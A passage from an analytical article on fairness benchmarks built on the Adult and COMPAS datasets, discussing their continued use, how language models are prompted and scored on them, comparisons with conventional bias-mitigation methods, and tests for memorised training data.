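4. The reviewers examine the method closely and the claims about courts much less, so mistakes survive and later papers copy them.

They base this on their own experience as authors and reviewers, and don't measure how often papers are rejected for not using COMPAS. But their account fits how some recent papers justify their choice of datasets. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) uses Adult, COMPAS and three other datasets, and states that they are well established and need no further cleaning. Barenstein had reported the cutoff error in the COMPAS data six years earlier.

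Bao and colleagues encourage researchers to keep working on criminal justice, alongside specialists who know how the records came about. They also ask for more documentation of the datasets and for tests of how methods fail when their assumptions are slightly wrong. When a paper is about a method and not about courts, they want reviewers to accept a well-designed simulation in place of criminal justice data.

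A defender of COMPAS can reply that a purely technical comparison misleads nobody if the paper clearly says it draws no conclusions about courts. But that disclaimer gives up the main advantage of COMPAS over a simulation, its real data, and some readers may still take the result as advice to judges.

### The case for keeping both datasets

The most practical argument for using Adult and COMPAS is that new results can be compared with earlier ones. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) reuses all 44 tasks of an earlier study, which combine 11 pairings of dataset and protected attributes with four types of model. Adult and COMPAS supply six of the 11 pairings. Readers can therefore compare the two studies knowing that the choice of data doesn't explain any difference in their findings.

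Results can be compared across papers when one study copies another's tasks exactly, but most papers don't do this. *FairSplit*, like other papers, uses only the black and white defendants in COMPAS, but it measures fairness between four groups defined by sex and age, so its gap isn't comparable with the racial gap in those papers.

Rerunning the older methods avoids this problem and now takes little computing time. The main run of the FairGround experiment, with thousands of models, took 11 hours on one machine with 76 processor cores. Comparability is therefore a good reason to include Adult or COMPAS among several datasets, but not to use only these two.

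The census tasks share most of the merits of the older datasets, including real differences in base rates. In the 2018 income task, an ordinary model has a gap of nearly 18 points between white and black people, so there is a large disparity for a mitigation method to reduce.

Fabris and colleagues add that using a standard dataset signals that the author did not make up the data to fit the algorithm. This benefit is harder to replace. An author with 44 datasets and 136 scenarios to choose from can report only the ten on which a new method looks best, without saying so, whereas readers would notice if Adult were missing. A fixed collection chosen by someone else would give the same protection, but only if reviewers came to expect it as they now expect Adult.

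Opponents can answer that a fixed test also favours some methods. Researchers have been designing and tuning methods on Adult since 2009 and on COMPAS since 2016. Even if no author adjusts a method to suit the data, the methods that survive are those that happened to do well on these two datasets. FairGround's count of winners is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

Some uses of the datasets avoid most of these objections. For example, Elzayn and Goldin's check of their accounting identity doesn't depend on whether re-arrest measures crime, because the identity would also hold on data about commuting.

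A paper can also keep the old datasets as a secondary test. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents FairTFM, a model that learns from artificial tables and then makes predictions on real ones. Its main test uses 120 tasks from folktables. To see whether the results depended on census data, the study added 12 tasks from older benchmarks, including Adult and COMPAS. On these, FairTFM's gaps were 39% to 50% smaller than those of TabPFN, a comparable model without fairness training, which was a larger reduction than on the census tasks. Its accuracy was 5.2% lower than TabPFN's. These figures are averages over all 12 tasks, so the model could have done badly on one or two of them.

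## Language models tested on Adult and COMPAS

A large language model can predict income or re-arrest without training on the dataset if a researcher writes each row out as text. Researchers now use Adult and COMPAS this way to look for bias in language models and to compare the models with conventional methods for reducing bias.

### From a row to a prediction

Here is an invented row in Adult's format, without the survey weight and the duplicate education column:

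> 41, State-gov, Bachelors, Divorced, Adm-clerical, Unmarried, Black, Female, 0, 0, 40, United-States

As a prompt, it could read:

> Age is 41, employer is state government, education is bachelor's degree, marital status is divorced, occupation is clerical, relationship is unmarried, race is black, sex is female, capital gain is 0, capital loss is 0, hours per week is 40, native country is United States. Is this person's annual income above $50,000? Answer yes or no.

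Prompt wording varies between papers. Li and colleagues join each column name to its value with "is", as here. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, put each column on its own line and replace codes such as "State-gov" with plain descriptions, which improved their results in early trials on Adult. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) turns the row into a short narrative and instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. Many prompts also contain demonstrations, which are other rows with their correct labels.

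The researcher must then convert the model's answer into a 0 or a 1. A program can search the text for "yes" or "no", or for a label in brackets, which *Prompt Fairness* requires the model to give along with an explanation. Xian and colleagues instead read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" 0.28, with the rest spread over other words, the predicted chance of a high income is 0.12/0.40, or 30%. They then correct these probabilities with a logistic regression fitted to rows with known labels.

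The researcher then computes group gaps as for any other model, except that some answers may be unusable. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, but gives no usable answer for 20 of the remaining 70 women. If the researcher drops those 20, the rate for women rises to 30 of 80, or 37.5%, which creates a gap of 7.5 points. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) drops such answers. A paper that does so should report how many it dropped in each group.

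A zero gap between groups can also be meaningless. Tenorio and colleagues tested three small Google models that had not been trained to follow instructions. On COMPAS, the models treated the groups equally only because they gave every defendant the same prediction instead of doing the task.

### Language models against conventional methods

In a paper published in April 2026, Li and colleagues compared eight conventional mitigation methods, each with four types of model, with eight ways of choosing the demonstrations in a prompt for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They used Adult, COMPAS and Credit, a file of 30,000 credit card customers labelled by whether they defaulted. One prompting method picks 16 random rows, another flips some of their labels, and the others control the mix of groups and labels, some after searching for the fairest set. They tested every method on the same random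 20% of the data, in three runs.

The conventional methods were more accurate, averaging about 76% compared with 69%, and had smaller gaps. The table gives the average demographic parity difference in percentage points.

| Task | Conventional methods | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| Adult, race | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| COMPAS, sex | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| COMPAS, race | 11.6 | 38.9 |
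| Credit, sex | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Credit, age | 3.5 | 6.8 |

Li and colleagues report that the gap is 48% smaller overall for the conventional methods. Much of that difference comes from race in COMPAS, and the gap is 31% smaller when that case is excluded.

The COMPAS result by race is also strange. Without demonstrations, the language model had a gap of 61 points, while the COMPAS score has a gap of 17 to 27 points, depending on how the two groups are defined. The model's gap was 78 points among people with no new arrest, and the paper's averaged metric implies a gap of 47 points among people with a new arrest. The model must therefore have distinguished the two outcomes far better in one racial group than in the other, whereas the COMPAS score distinguishes them about equally well for black and white defendants. This is unusual enough to justify checking the code, which is public.

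The conventional methods still had smaller average gaps than the stronger models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on Adult, the only dataset in this part of the study. However, the averages include the label-flipping prompts, which made some models much less accurate. Without any demonstrations, GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate on the Adult task by sex, close to the conventional average of 83.4%, but its demographic parity difference was 26 points, compared with 11 for the conventional methods. With demonstrations chosen by the best-performing search, that difference fell to 16 points, and GPT-5's equal opportunity difference was slightly smaller than the conventional average. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the comparison does not show how the newest ones would do.

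#### Why earlier papers looked better

Earlier papers had reported good results for language models, and Li and colleagues traced this partly to the test data. Those papers often used equal numbers of people from each combination of group and label. This makes the base rates equal, which removes the demographic parity difference that even a perfect model would otherwise have on Adult. When Li and colleagues replaced 512 balanced Adult rows with 512 random ones, the average demographic parity difference for the prompting methods rose from about 5 to 13 points.

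They also report a 50% rise in the equal opportunity difference, but this is probably mostly noise. Balancing should not change that metric on average, because the metric compares only people with the same label. The average hardly moved for sex, from 8.6 to 8.0 points. It doubled for race, from 7.6 to 16.2, but a random set of 512 rows contains only about a dozen high-income people who aren't white.

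#### More training data

A prompt with 16 demonstrations uses a tiny part of the training data, so Li and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, continuing the models' training on the full training set. This roughly halved the gaps compared with prompting. Fine-tuned GPT-4o mini reached 87% accuracy on Adult and 67.5% on COMPAS, both higher than the conventional models without mitigation. But fine-tuning had no significant fairness advantage over the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons. Each run cost about $8 and took about an hour.

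Language models can also provide the inputs for conventional fairness methods. Xian and colleagues had language models estimate the probability of each of the four combinations of income and sex for each person in Adult, then trained conventional fairness methods on these estimates. This worked better than training on the original columns when there were fewer than 1,000 training rows, but worse when there were more. A language model may therefore be most useful where labelled data are scarce, which is not the case for Adult.

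### Bias in code that language models write

Chen and colleagues ask a different question about COMPAS. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini write short programs that decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and tested the programs instead of the models' own predictions. For each setting they collected 100 programs and followed these steps:

1. Run the program on every distinct profile in the data.
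2. Change one protected attribute, such as sex, and run it again with everything else the same.
3. Count the program as biased if the result changes for more than 10% of the profiles.

They chose the 10% limit themselves and acknowledge that no theory provides one. The table gives the share of programs that exceeded the limit when the models could choose which columns to use.

| Data and attribute | GPT-4o | Gemini |
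|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, age | 82% | 75% |
| COMPAS, sex | 74% | 69% |
| COMPAS, race | 7% | 20% |
| Adult, sex | 78% | 84% |
| Adult, race | 0% | 0% |
| Adult, marital status | 93% | 93% |

The results depended heavily on the prompt. When Chen and colleagues first asked GPT-4o which attributes the task required and then gave it the list of columns, the figure for race in COMPAS rose from 7% to 80%. When they told it which attribute was protected, all the figures fell to zero, because the programs tended to leave that attribute out.

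A program can pass this test and still have a large gap between groups. Suppose a program for Adult predicts a high income for everyone listed as "husband" in the relationship column. Changing only the sex column never changes the result, so the program counts as unbiased, although nearly all the people it selects are men. The test also does not use the recorded outcomes, so a program that rated every defendant as high risk would pass, and one that used age would fail even if age made its predictions more accurate.

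*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) turns COMPAS records into 300 short case descriptions, with actual charges, ages and numbers of earlier offences, and gives them to GPT-5.2. It makes similar changes to 200 of them, varying the defendant's name or race. The answers changed more often than they did for invented cases. But the figure for invented cases pools eleven models, so the difference could come from the choice of model rather than the use of real records.

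### What a model may remember

Adult has been public since 1996 and COMPAS since 2016, so the text used to train a language model may well include both. A model could then repeat a label it has seen instead of predicting it. Many researchers don't check for this. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) looked at five papers that used public datasets and found no such check in any of them.

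Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, developed four tests for memorised tables:

- Show the model the first rows of the file and ask for the next ones.
- Show it several consecutive rows from a random place and ask for the next row.
- Show it a random row without one highly distinctive value and ask for that value.
- Show it consecutive rows and ask only for the beginning of the next.

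GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue Adult's opening rows word for word, but three other tests found no evidence that either model had memorised the rest. The opening rows of popular datasets often appear in published programming notebooks, so they occur many times in a model's training data.

Bordt and colleagues tested whether memorisation raised GPT-4's accuracy by giving it 20 demonstrations and presenting the data in four forms. They did the same with a similar income task from the 2022 census survey, which the model showed no sign of having memorised.

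| Form of the data | Adult | Census survey, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 78% |
| Some digits slightly changed | 81% | 78% |
| Columns renamed, values rounded | 79% | 77% |
| Names removed, numbers rescaled | 63% | 57% |

Accuracy on the memorised datasets fell by an average of 6 points when the data looked unfamiliar. On Adult it fell by only 2 points, compared with 1 on the new data, so memory probably added little there. The large drop in the last row suggests that the model relied on what the columns mean, for instance that managers usually earn more than cleaners.

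Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated the four tests on six newer open-weight models, and none could reproduce any of Adult. The researchers then tried an easier, multiple-choice test, in which they hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and offered five possible sets of values. The models chose correctly between 44% and 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. By this standard, Adult was familiar to all six models in the multiple-choice test, and Credit to five.

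This doesn't show that the models memorized individual records. In one sample question, the row describes someone with a professional degree, and only one of the five options includes a professional occupation. The others have clerical or farm work, so a person who had never seen Adult could make a good guess. The models also did well above chance on scrambled rows that kept only the usual values of each column. On the real rows, they did not significantly beat a simple program that uses how common each value is. Silvestri and colleagues deliberately count any advantage over chance as contamination, because it means the data is not wholly unfamiliar to the model.

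Neither paper tested COMPAS. A model may have learned little of the file but a lot about the public argument over it. If it associates the task with news articles about racial bias, its answers may differ from those it would give about an unfamiliar set of defendants, and nobody has measured the direction of the difference.

Li and colleagues point out that leaked data would more likely have helped the language models in their comparison, and that the conventional methods still did better. This is a fair defence of their ranking, but it doesn't apply when a paper reports a small gap in error rates for a language model, because a model that had memorised every label would have no gap. Testing on data released after the model was trained, as Bordt and colleagues did with the 2022 survey, avoids the problem.

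### What these tests leave out

A test on Adult or COMPAS measures how a model responds to one kind of prompt, built from an old table and usually requiring a one-word answer. Most people use language models for other things, such as drafting a job application or asking for legal advice. Predictions about rows of Adult would not reveal, for example, whether a model gives women more cautious advice about salary negotiations.

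Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Tenorio and colleagues tested a model trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single training example. It preferred stereotyped sentences less often than two comparable models did, but was not consistently fairer on Adult. Xian and colleagues likewise consider it unclear whether reducing stereotypes in a model's text would reduce group gaps in its predictions.

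The main argument for using the tables is that they record outcomes. A test that changes a defendant's name can show that the name affects the answer, but not which answer was right. With COMPAS, a researcher can count how often a model wrongly predicts re-arrest for black and white defendants, which most bias tests for language models don't allow. This comparison is only as reliable as the re-arrest label. For income, the newer census tasks also record outcomes, and the model is less likely to have seen the answers.
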